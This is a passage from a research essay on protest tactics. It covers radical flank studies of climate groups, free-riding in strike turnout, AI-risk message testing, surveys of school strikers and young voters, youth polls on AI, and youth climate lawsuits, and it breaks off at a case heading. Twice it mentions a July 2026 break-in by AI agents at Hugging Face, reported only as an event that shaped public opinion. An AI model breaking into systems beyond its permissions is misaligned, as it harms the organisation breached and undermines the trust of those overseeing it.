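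Attention can also help in a way these sums leave out, by forcing politicians to take up an issue they would rather ignore. The best evidence on this concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022 that disrupted traffic, sporting events and museums to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, analysed three years of newspaper coverage alongside opinion surveys. The group got far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small actions overshadowed a London march at least a hundred times the size of the group's largest protest.

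In an online survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Many of the others thought it wanted to stop all use of fossil fuels at once. Press coverage contributed to this. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 articles mentioning the group in the left-leaning *Guardian* stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, when coverage focused on the protests themselves, only 2 of 34 did. In a larger survey, 16% of the public had a favourable view of the group.

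Berglund and colleagues found very little change in public concern about climate change over the same years, so the dislike did not spread to the cause. Newspaper articles on oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in coverage of the protests. That summer the Conservative government defended new licences partly by attacking Just Stop Oil, and opinion moved against a ban on them, mainly among Conservative voters. By February 2025 it had moved back. Ministers also cited the group to justify stricter laws against protest. Just Stop Oil helped make licences a national issue, but it could not control how its opponents used that issue. It stopped its disruptive protests in 2025 and claimed victory, since the new Labour government had adopted a ban on new licences. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Labour would have done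 so anyway.

### The radical flank effect

A movement's most radical groups, even if unpopular themselves, could also raise or lower support for its moderate groups. This is called the radical flank effect. People might think that all climate activists are vandals, which would hurt the moderates, or that those who lobby and petition are quite reasonable by comparison.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group named Climate Action Today, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied separately. Some participants read that the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and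 bottles at their employees' cars. Its aim was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, ran petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

| Average response to the moderate group (a higher number means more) | After reading about a peaceful group | After reading about a violent group |
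|---|---|---|
| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act on its behalf | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| How radical its tactics seem | 19.1 | 14.9 |

The moderate group had not changed, but by contrast with a group that threw stones it looked less radical, and people identified with it more and supported it more. The gain in support was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate group gained 0.24 points of support, while violent tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points on the same scale. Support for the broader cause did not fall in either experiment.

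Radical aims had much less effect than radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year did not significantly change any response to the moderate group. The researchers suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements. The average responses also weakly suggest that extreme aims can reduce the benefit of extreme tactics. In the animal rights experiment, violence raised support for the moderate group by 0.42 points when the violent group's aims were moderate, but by only 0.05 points when it wanted to end all use of animals for food. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064), and the corresponding difference in the climate experiment was well within the range of chance.

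The design probably favoured a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast easy to see. If weeks had passed, they might have remembered only that climate activists throw stones. The comparison was also with a movement of two peaceful groups, so the experiment can't show whether a moderate group does better alongside a violent one than alone.

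Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Participants in the French experiment did not become more supportive of a moderate group after reading about extreme tactics, though the sample should have been large enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments using made-up newspaper articles about local campaigns. The British experiment, with 485 participants, concerned sustainable food at a university, and the American one, with 455, concerned opposition to fracking. In the British experiment, a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American one, it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

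### Surveys around real disruption

Nearly all these experiments have the same limits. Participants, usually recruited online, read a few paragraphs about a group that is often fictional, and answer questions before the annoyance has had time to fade. They say what they would do, but don't have to do it. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) note that the studies finding negative effects for disruptive groups have mostly been laboratory experiments with fictional activists, while studies of real groups tend to find neutral or positive effects. They suggest that an experiment captures a first reaction, which may weaken as people get used to a group. Research on animal rights protests gives this some support. In *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards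 animals*, the research organisation Social Change Lab reports that disruptive protests harmed attitudes in its experiment, but that its later research suggests the initial backlash does not last.

Researchers can avoid some of these limits by questioning the same people before and after a real protest. From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov interview 1,741 people just before the protests. YouGov interviewed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

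The study's moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity. By Social Change Lab's own account, the share of people who supported it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise alone is weak evidence, because the annual UN climate conference took place in the same fortnight. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased the most also warmed the most to Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007 for support), which is better evidence.

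This was not a randomised experiment, and someone who started to follow the climate news that week would have heard more about everything. Social Change Lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policy, yet increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support for policy, though not significantly so. That is a reasonable reply, but the effect is tiny even if it is entirely real. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 more support for Friends of the Earth, which gives a gain of about 0.02. Average support rose by 0.06, so the blockade would account for about a third of the rise. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them, much as in the laboratory.

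Opinion on climate policy may have split a little. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policy less, while among people who felt a strong connection, they tended to support it more. This pattern was clear in comparisons between people but weak in changes within each person (p = 0.14). Social Change Lab had also commissioned three polls of about 2,000 people each around protests in spring 2022, and found no loss of support for climate policy.

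Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that uses mass civil disobedience, disrupted central London for ten days in April 2019. In *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?*, Kountouris and Williams (2022) compared people who happened to answer a survey before the protest with people who answered after it. Those interviewed afterwards were less likely to oppose green policies and behaviour, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly goods. The researchers found no change in how serious or how close people thought the environmental crisis was, and no sign that the protest had alienated the public from greener living.

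Kenward and Brick, in *Large-scale disruptive activism strengthened environmental attitudes in the United Kingdom*, followed a national panel of 832 people through the same weeks and reached a more favourable conclusion, that the protest probably raised concern about the environment. Opinion about activism itself became slightly more polarised, but overall support for it did not fall. They also ran an experiment in which 1,441 people saw different media reports of the protest. Other events that month may have affected both before-and-after comparisons. As Barasi (2019) pointed out in *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change*, the BBC broadcast a major climate documentary by David Attenborough during the protest, and Greta Thunberg visited London. The evidence that ten days of disruption did not cause a large backlash is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raised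 concern.

Mayrhofer and colleagues tested the radical flank effect on Fridays for Future (FFF) in Germany, using 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. They had a language model rate how favourable each text was to FFF and checked the model against human raters. They then asked whether more coverage of Last Generation, the road-blocking group, led to friendlier treatment of FFF than more coverage of FFF's own protests did. When Last Generation had been in the news a lot over the previous 30 days, articles became more favourable to FFF. Comments also became more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but less favourable in right-leaning ones.

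The study found no benefit in articles over longer periods, and the effect in left-leaning comments turned negative. People who comment on news sites are also an unrepresentative sample. Even in the left-leaning outlets, 60% of comments opposed FFF, at a time when most articles favoured it. But the study covers years of news coverage of real groups, which a questionnaire cannot do, and its results fit the pattern elsewhere. When a radical group helps more moderate ones, the benefit is small and brief, and it comes mostly from people already sympathetic to them.

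This benefit depends on the public seeing the moderates and the radicals as separate groups. Simpson and colleagues expect it to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade people that the two are really one organisation, and to grow if the moderates openly keep their distance. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements like the climate movement, where people can easily tell the factions apart. A movement with only a few little-known groups may not have a moderate wing that the public could come to support.

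### Children and their parents

German election data suggested that strikers influenced their parents' votes. An American experiment supports that idea more firmly, though it involved lessons rather than protest. In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson and colleagues, 2019), some middle-school teachers in coastal North Carolina taught a climate course in which each pupil interviewed a parent, while others taught as usual. Concern about climate change rose more among parents whose children took the course. Fathers and conservative parents, who had been among the least concerned, changed the most, and daughters were more persuasive than sons.

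These are the people whom activists find hardest to reach, and a child talking to them at home does not provoke the reaction that a stranger protesting on a motorway does. But the course required a conversation, so a teenager who goes to a strike and never mentions it at home may have no such effect. A student who lives away at university also has fewer chances to talk.

### Does the promise of a big crowd bring people out?

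Organisers usually try to attract people by announcing how many others will come. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, tested this tactic on the global climate strike of 20 September 2019, the first to which organisers explicitly invited adults. Two weeks beforehand they recruited adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, and 1,510 completed all three surveys. In the first survey, respondents said whether they planned to go and guessed what share of the other respondents would go. The average guess was 25%, and 11% later said they had attended their city's rally.

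In the second survey, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the participants how many respondents in their city were planning or inclined to go, which was 33% to 37% depending on the city. Most had not known this. Compared with the control group, those who had guessed too low raised their estimate of turnout by about 4 points, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 5.5. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could use these shifts to work out how a person's expectations affected their own decision.

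People were less likely to join the strike when they expected higher turnout. A rise of one percentage point in expected turnout lowered a person's own chance of going by 0.67 points. For someone who learned that the strike was more popular than they had thought, the chance fell by nearly 3 points, which is a lot when only 11% went. Economists call this free-riding. One more person adds little to a large crowd, so a sympathiser can stay at home and still get the result.

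A simple survey would have suggested the opposite. People who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to attend, probably because enthusiasts think others are enthusiastic too. It took randomly assigned information to separate the effect of expectations from differences between the people who held them.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.3 to 1.1. It relies on self-reported attendance, collected in December because of a technical problem. It also assumes that the information affected attendance only through expected turnout, but hearing that a third of respondents were inclined to go might also have made the event seem more conventional. The information shifted expectations by only about five points, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a campaign that doubles them.

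Even so, free-riding would weaken any recruitment drive. Suppose a campaign would raise turnout by 10 points if people ignored what others would do, but everyone correctly foresees the final turnout. Each extra point of turnout then deters 0.67 points, so the gain y satisfies y = 10 − 0.67y. This gives y ≈ 6, two-fifths less than the campaign would otherwise achieve.

It is less clear whether this applies to students. A similar experiment among students in Hong Kong during the pro-democracy protests also found that people were less likely to attend if they expected others to. But a study of Chile's 2011 school protests found that pupils were more likely to skip class when others in their network did. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite both studies and leave the conflict open. One theoretical explanation is that people free-ride when a protest has modest aims but need each other when it aims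 to overturn the whole order. A simpler possibility is that the Chilean pupils were responding to classmates, whose company makes skipping school less risky and less dull, while the Germans were responding to a percentage of strangers.

This suggests that organisers need different messages for different people. Telling sympathetic adults that thousands are coming may give them a reason to stay at home. Telling them that the march is short of people, if that's true, may work better, although the German study didn't test such a message. For pupils and students, it is probably more useful to say which of their friends will be there. Organisers can still publicise a large turnout to journalists and politicians afterwards.

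### Experiments on AI-risk messages

AI safety campaigners now face the same choices about tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a movement that mostly worked behind the scenes has taken up protests, hunger strikes and other visible campaigning. No randomised experiments appear to have tested how the public reacts to AI protest. Results on road blockades may not carry over to hunger strikes, because Feinberg and colleagues define an extreme action by harm or disruption to others, and hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days to demand that Anthropic pause its work, and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records no reported dialogue from the company. Nobody seems to have measured how the strike affected public sympathy.

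More experiments have tested messages about AI risk, and campaigners and consultants ran several of them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of human extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the threat to their own lives. Harms closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. The summary published by the Centre for Future Generations, which co-wrote the paper, emphasises risks to jobs and to children. This fits the climate evidence on identification, but the message that worries people most may not lead to the policy campaigners want. For example, a parent who wants chatbots kept away from children can get that without any limit on the most powerful systems.

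A real event may make catastrophic risk from AI easier to believe. In August 2026 the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. Its researchers had planned to earn trust by starting with everyday worries about AI, then introduce catastrophic risk. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that catastrophic risk became plausible only with an example of actual harm, which was the break-in that July by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the same tests also used a new script that openly admitted how much the danger sounds like Hollywood, and respondents began to mention films such as *Terminator*. Because both changes were made at once and there was no random assignment, the test can't show which of them mattered.

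*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. The median estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. That is a big shift for one evening, but people who come to such a talk are already interested in the subject, and half of them began with an estimate of at least 50%. The study had no control group, and the second survey came straight after the talk, when the speaker's arguments were fresh in people's minds.

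Support for a demand also depends on the alternative people compare it with. In a poll described in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one built without any AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the safeguards. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the wording of the options may be slanted, but a fall of 19 points is much larger than any of the radical flank effects. A group that calls for a freeze on AI development can expect to lose a good part of its support as soon as someone offers a credible set of rules. In the climate experiment, extreme demands did not make the moderate group look more moderate, so calling for a freeze may not make those rules look more moderate either.

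## Surveys of strikers and young voters

Experiments show how people react to reading about a protest, but not who goes to one. Social scientists found out who went to the school strikes by handing out flyers in the crowds.

### Who joined the strikes

*Protest for a future*, by Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues, reports on a survey of strikers in 13 European cities on 15 March 2019. At each march, one researcher counted rows and pointed to one person every few rows, with the gap depending on the expected size of the crowd. A second researcher gave that person a flyer with a link to an online questionnaire. They divided the work because interviewers who choose for themselves tend to pick people who look approachable. The researchers handed out about 10,000 flyers and received 1,905 responses. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, reports on a second survey that September,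 in which a larger team received 3,154 responses in 19 cities, including New York, Sydney and Mexico City.

| | March 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 21 | 28 |
| Aged 14 to 19 | 45% | 31% |
| Women and girls | 58% | 59% |
| Came alone, aged 25 or under | 5% | 9% |
| Came alone, aged 26 or over | 25% | 24% |
| Heard about the strike mainly on social media | 33% | 41% |

The crowds became older because organisers had asked adults to come. The two surveys covered different sets of cities, but the teenage share also fell in six of the seven countries in both. In Sweden, 80% of the September strikers were 26 or older, twice the share in March, according to Uppsala University's *New study* (2020). Ages already varied widely between cities in the spring, when the median was 16 in Amsterdam and 40 in Brussels. By autumn the school strike had become a general climate march in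 many places.

Girls outnumbered boys by about two to one among the school pupils in March, and by more than that among teenagers in September. At earlier European demonstrations that researchers surveyed in the same way, 47% of participants were female. In March, 71% of the pupils had at least one parent with a university degree.

About 38% of the pupils had never been to a demonstration before, with shares ranging from 23% in Brussels to 51% in Bremen. First-timers usually make up about 10% of a demonstration, but any crowd of 16-year-olds will include many of them, so the comparison somewhat overstates the strikes' success at attracting newcomers.

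The strikers had little faith in politicians on climate. Only about 10% of pupils and 8% of adults agreed that governments can be relied on to solve environmental problems. Yet 91% of respondents had come partly to press politicians to act, and about half had doubts about whether the demonstration would work. But in Berlin, half of the pupils said they trusted the national government "somewhat", and another fifth trusted it more. By September, hope that policy could deal with climate change had slipped a little in most of the cities covered by both surveys. Even then, 54% of strikers aged 25 or under felt hopeful about it, compared with 38% of older ones.

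These figures come from the minority who answered. The response rate in March ranged from 12% in Amsterdam to 30% in Stockholm, and in September from 8% in Mexico City to 34% in Helsinki. The Mexico City results come from 38 people. To check for bias, the researchers also asked every fifth person a few questions on the spot. In Stockholm, 76% of the people who answered only those questions were under 20, compared with 54% of those who completed the online questionnaire. Teenagers there were perhaps half as likely as adults to fill it in. In Berlin and Bremen, the two sets of answers were very similar.

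The March researchers didn't invite anyone under 14, so the real crowds were probably younger than the table suggests. People who finish a long questionnaire about politics are probably more interested in politics than the classmates who came with them, so the finding that 68% of the pupils were quite or very interested in politics is probably too high.

The surveys are most useful for showing how people came to join the strikes. Fewer than 3% of the pupils surveyed in March had come alone, and 87% were with friends. A third said that someone had personally asked them to come, usually a friend, and 72% had asked someone else to come. Teachers had invited about 17% of those asked, and parents about 15%. These figures support the suspicion, from the experiment on expected turnout, that pupils respond to their friends more than to news of a large crowd. Forty-five percent of the pupils also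 said that Thunberg had affected their decision to join.

None of this shows that striking changed anyone. The researchers questioned each person once, and only people who had come.

### Turnout since the 2019 peak

Nobody has independently counted the strikes worldwide. Fridays for Future publishes totals of the figures that local groups sent in for the whole week around each strike date. Many groups sent nothing, so the last column matters as much as the first.

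| Strike date | People (organisers' count) | Events | Share of events that reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2019 | 2,610,000 | 3,265 | 38% |
| 20 September 2019 | 4,440,000 | 5,800 | 60% |
| 27 September 2019 | 4,330,000 | 4,110 | 49% |
| 29 November 2019 | 1,190,000 | 3,822 | 22% |
| 25 September 2020 | 330,000 | 1,482 | 49% |
| 24 September 2021 | 1,450,000 | 2,065 | 46% |
| 25 March 2022 | 710,000 | 1,286 | 44% |
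| 23 September 2022 | 710,000 | 969 | 51% |
| 3 March 2023 | 470,000 | 605 | 45% |

Only 22% of events reported in the November 2019 strike week, so the true drop was smaller than the recorded one. September 2019 and September 2022 are easier to compare because their reporting rates are closer. Between those dates, the number of people fell by 84% and the number of events by 83%, so the average crowd hardly changed, and the movement shrank by losing places. Groups with small crowds may not have reported, which would hide some shrinkage. The partial recovery in September 2021 came two days before a German federal election.

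The organisers' totals are rough. Estimates for 15 March 2019 include 1.4 million, 1.6 million (Wahlström and colleagues) and 2.6 million (the table). For the September week, the campaign site Global Climate Strike gave 6.6 million, while de Moor and colleagues report 7.6 million. The table's two September dates add up to 8.8 million, which counts twice anyone who went on both Fridays.

Independent counts exist only for single cities. In Berlin in March 2019, the police counted 20,000 people and the organisers 25,000. For Berlin that September, the researchers could only give a range of 100,000 to 270,000. The German science news service idw attributes the upper figure to "organizers and others". The researchers also made their own estimates for seven cities in both March and September. Turnout rose in six of them, most of all in Stockholm, from at most 5,000 to at least 40,000. In Brussels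 it fell by half, from more than 30,000 to 15,000, so the movement there had already passed its peak.

The worldwide series stops in March 2023, and after that the best guide is press reports from German cities. The Berlin strike before the February 2025 election drew at most 3,000 people, compared with at least 100,000 in September 2019. That fall is too large for winter weather to explain.

### How young Germans voted afterwards

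Voting by young Germans changed even more sharply. The figures here are rounded from exit polls by Infratest dimap, which polls for the public broadcaster ARD. The German Greens usually do better in European elections than in federal ones, so each election is best compared with the last one of the same kind.

In the European election of May 2019, about a third of German voters under 25 chose the Greens, compared with a fifth of all voters. In 2024, when Germans could vote in a European election at 16 for the first time, only about one in nine under-25s chose them, a slightly smaller share than among all voters. The Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD each won about one in six under-25s, and small parties together won more than a quarter.

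In the 2021 federal election, just under a quarter of under-25s voted Green, barely more than voted for the pro-business Free Democrats. By 2025 the Green share had fallen to a tenth. The Left party came first with about a quarter, and the AfD second with about a fifth. The Greens lost support in every age group, but they lost far more among young voters, where they also lost the advantage they had held in 2019.

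When the generation that the strikes called out of school reached voting age, it voted Green no more than older voters did, which counts against the hope that the strikes had created a green generation. Voters aged 18 to 24 in February 2025 had been 12 to 19 in March 2019, almost exactly the age group that the strikes addressed. Most of the young people behind the Greens' success in May 2019 had already left school.

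But most of that generation never went on strike. Clean Energy Wire's *"Fridays for Future" strikes have expanded far beyond just students* gives an estimate of 1.4 million strikers across Germany in September 2019. If about a third of them were teenagers, as in the survey, that is nearly half a million, out of roughly five million Germans of secondary-school age. Suppose one in ten of the generation had struck, and that in 2025 20% of former strikers voted Green, compared with 10% of everyone else. The generation's Green vote would then be 11% instead of 10%. An exit poll could not detect that difference, so an age group's vote can't show whether striking had a lasting effect on those who took part.

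The reversal also does not contradict the gain of roughly half a point that Fabel and colleagues found between 2019 and 2021. That gain seemed to come through parents, and it is tiny compared with a swing of more than 20 points among young voters. Nobody knows how the Greens, who had spent three years in a quarrelsome coalition government, would have done in 2025 without the strikes. Siebler and colleagues add that the pandemic and Russia's war against Ukraine raised prices and made governments less willing to pay for climate protection.

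Young people who voted for a party other than the Greens may still care as much about the climate. The Left also wants strong climate policy, and some of its young voters may have moved there over rents or the war in Gaza. But the AfD, which a fifth of young voters chose, opposes most climate policy. The strikes did not make a generation of voters loyal to the Greens. They may have made some thousands of people more politically active for life, but only a study that follows the same strikers for years could show that.

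### What young people think about AI

Most polls of young people on AI come from the United States, and they show concern rising quickly. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. Among people under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 31% in 2021 and 47% in 2025. Only 11% were more excited than concerned.

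Whether young people are the most worried age group depends on the question. In the Pew survey, people over 65 were slightly more likely to be mainly concerned (59%). In a poll by YouGov (2026) that May, 64% of under-30s said AI was moving too fast, compared with 71% of all adults. Young people stand out when pollsters ask about the long run. Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026) shows that 48% of under-30s expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over.

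Jobs are the most common specific worry about AI. In June 2026, 73% of under-30s told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Government Technology's *Are young people confident that AI will improve their job prospects?* describes a Harvard poll in which 59% of 18- to 29-year-olds saw AI as a threat to their own prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. Only 26% called AI a major threat. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, but adds that research puts the actual share lower.

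Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in early 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Gallup*, reports that 74% of the school pupils among them thought AI was likely to make learning harder. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that, across the whole group, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 22% to 31% within a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. One of Gallup's researchers suspects that poor prospects for entry-level workers are causing the anger.

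Fear of losing control of AI, the main concern of student AI safety groups, ranks lower. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March about the risks of AI. Voters under 35 emphasized superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) less than voters as a whole did, and were much more worried about AI's effect on the environment. Both groups worried most about misinformation and the loss of independent thinking.

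Young people use AI even though they distrust it. YPulse's *Even though Gen Z is most worried about AI, they’ve used chatbots* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 66% of the youngest adults had used a chatbot, up from 55% in 2024 and more than in any other age group. In the Gallup survey, 51% used AI at least weekly, only four points more than the year before, according to its co-sponsor, the Walton Family Foundation (2026).

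### Where AI ranks among young people's concerns

AI ranks much lower when voters compare it with other issues. In the Yale poll, voters saw pairs of issues from a list of 30 and chose the one that mattered more to their vote. They chose the cost of living in 84% of the pairs that included it, and AI in 24%. Only two issues scored lower. The pollsters list the issues that voters under 35 chose at least ten points more often than voters overall. Climate change is on that list and AI isn't, so AI probably scored no higher than about 34% among young voters.

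The spring 2026 Harvard Youth Poll asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most. Economic issues led with 28% (Harvard IOP, *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service*, 2026). Housing and crime are listed separately at 1% each, but AI is not listed. Concern about AI may have prompted some of the economic answers, though only 1% named jobs or unemployment. The poll came before the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July, so AI may rank higher now.

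By contrast, the share of Germans who named the environment among the most pressing issues rose nearly sixfold in 2019, to almost 60%. That figure covers adults of all ages, but young people probably cared at least as much, given how many of them voted Green. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ, but AI in 2026 looks more like climate before the strikes than climate at their height. Concern about an issue can rise quickly, as it did in Germany, and it can also fall. Only 2% of young Americans in the Harvard poll named the environment as their top concern.

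### Why concern seldom becomes action

Compared with that 2%, 47% in the poll wanted stronger government action on the climate even if the economy grew more slowly, which shows how little an opinion can mean for behaviour. Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, whereas naming one top concern means leaving out all the others, and going to a demonstration takes an afternoon. Only 13% of the young people in the Harvard poll said they had attended a political rally or demonstration on any subject, and 8% had taken part in a political or issue-based organisation in the past year. If a tenth of those who went to a rally had gone to one about AI, that would be 1.3% of the age group, compared with the 55% who are mainly concerned about AI.

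The strike surveys suggest that whether young people protest depends more on an invitation from a friend than on whether they feel discouraged. Half of the respondents in the Harvard poll said people like them have no say in what the government does, which could discourage them from protesting, but about half of the strikers in March 2019 doubted that their demonstration would work and still came. Pupils in 2019 also had a fixed date and one simple demand. A young American who is uneasy about AI may never have met anyone who is organising against it. Young people also worry about different things, and a graduate who can't find a first job, a pupil who thinks chatbots are ruining lessons and a student who fears losing control of AI would not necessarily join the same protest.

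In 2019, young Germans who worried about the climate could vote for a party that had campaigned on it for decades, but American voters have no such party for AI. *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?* (Wright, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 44% of adults trusted neither Democrats nor Republicans to handle AI responsibly. Until a party or candidate takes a clear position on AI, voters who care about the issue have little way to show that at the ballot box.

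## Court records: what the youth climate lawsuits won and lost

People too young to vote can sue, with a parent or guardian acting for them. Youth climate plaintiffs have won important cases in Germany, South Korea and Montana, but have lost every case they brought against the US federal government. In the cases they lost, judges usually ruled that they had come to the wrong court or had asked for something no court could order. Few cases failed because a judge doubted the science. A student who wanted to sue over AI would face the same objections.

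### Juliana v. United States

In August 2015 Our Children's Trust, the law firm Julia Olson founded, sued the federal government in Oregon on behalf of 21 young people. They argued that the government had knowingly promoted an energy system that would destabilise the climate, thereby violating their rights to life, liberty and property. According to Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Youth-Led Climate Case*, they wanted the government to phase out carbon emissions and carry out national plans to repair the damage.

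A US federal court will not consider a claim until the plaintiffs show that they have standing, the legal right to bring the case. They need an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that the court can remedy. Lawyers call the last requirement redressability.

In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed Juliana v. United States by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was already harming some of the plaintiffs and that federal policy was a substantial cause, but held that the courts could not provide a remedy. It reasoned that declaring the policy unconstitutional would not reduce emissions by itself, and that ordering a national plan to cut them would put judges in charge of energy decisions that belong to Congress and the president. Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that sees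 an asteroid coming and shuts down the only defences.

The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration. In 2024 the appeals court ordered the trial judge to dismiss that version too, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 24 March 2025. In almost ten years the case never reached trial, and the Justice Department fought it through three administrations.

### Lighthiser v. Trump

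Our Children's Trust brought a narrower case in 2025. Twenty-two young people, several of them too young to vote, challenged three executive orders that President Trump had signed to increase fossil fuel production. The Climate Litigation Database's *Lighthiser v. Trump* summarises the trial judge's ruling of 15 October 2025. The judge found that climate change was already harming the plaintiffs and that the orders would add meaningfully to carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which met the injury and causation requirements for standing. But to enforce a ban on the orders, the court would have had to examine every climate-related step that any agency had taken since Trump took office. The judge dismissed the case and told the plaintiffs to take it to the politicians or the voters.

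The plaintiffs did worse on appeal. In *Lighthiser v. Trump*, decided on 2 June 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges appointed by three different presidents agreed that the plaintiffs had shown neither that the orders caused their injuries nor that a court could redress them. The orders told agencies to promote fossil fuels within existing law. An agency weighs many things before it approves a mine or repeals a rule, and it might have done the same without the orders, so the judges considered the link to the plaintiffs' injuries too speculative. They did not decide whether the injuries themselves were sufficient.

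On redress, the judges asked how a ban would work in practice. They asked whether a court would have to search officials' motives for hidden reliance on the orders if an agency approved a gas pipeline, and what would happen if the agency cited another law as well. They also objected that one lawsuit against hundreds of agency decisions would bypass the procedures Congress had set for challenging them one at a time. The ruling is unpublished, so it sets no precedent, but it relies on *Juliana*, which does. Earlier in 2026, the same court dismissed *G.B. v. EPA*, another suit by young people, against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), partly for the same reasons.

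Olson complained, in Inside Climate News' *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*, that the judges had told children to file hundreds of separate cases. On 10 August, Clark (2026), in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*, reported that no judge on the full court wanted to rehear the appeal. The lawyers then did as the judges had suggested and challenged a single decision. On 16 November 2026, 21 people aged 1 to 27 asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the EPA's repeal of most of a 2024 rule that limited carbon emissions from power plants. Sixteen of them had also sued over Trump's orders. Drugmand (2026), in *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*, reports the plaintiffs' estimate that the repeal will add more carbon dioxide a year than California's energy use produces.

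*Lighthiser v. EPA* should do better on redress, because judges regularly overturn agency rules, and overturning this one would restore the old limits. But the US Constitution doesn't mention the environment, so the petitioners still have to persuade the court that the rights to life and liberty forbid the government from withdrawing a pollution rule.

### Sacchi and Duarte Agostinho

In *Sacchi v. Argentina*, Greta Thunberg and 15 other children complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child in September 2019 about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee rejected the case in 2021 because the children had not first gone to court in those countries. The children had argued that separate cases in five legal systems would take too long and probably fail. The committee did accept for the first time that a state can be responsible for harm that its emissions do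 to children abroad.

Six young Portuguese people took Portugal and 32 other European states to the European Court of Human Rights. They had begun their campaign after forest fires killed more than 100 people in Portugal in 2017. In April 2024 the court ruled that they were outside the jurisdiction of every state except Portugal, and that they should have tried the Portuguese courts first. On the same day it upheld a complaint by an association of older Swiss women who had sued only Switzerland and had already lost at every level of the Swiss courts. The Portuguese case, *Duarte Agostinho*, was more ambitious, which is largely why the court never decided whether the young people's rights had been violated.

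### Held v. Montana

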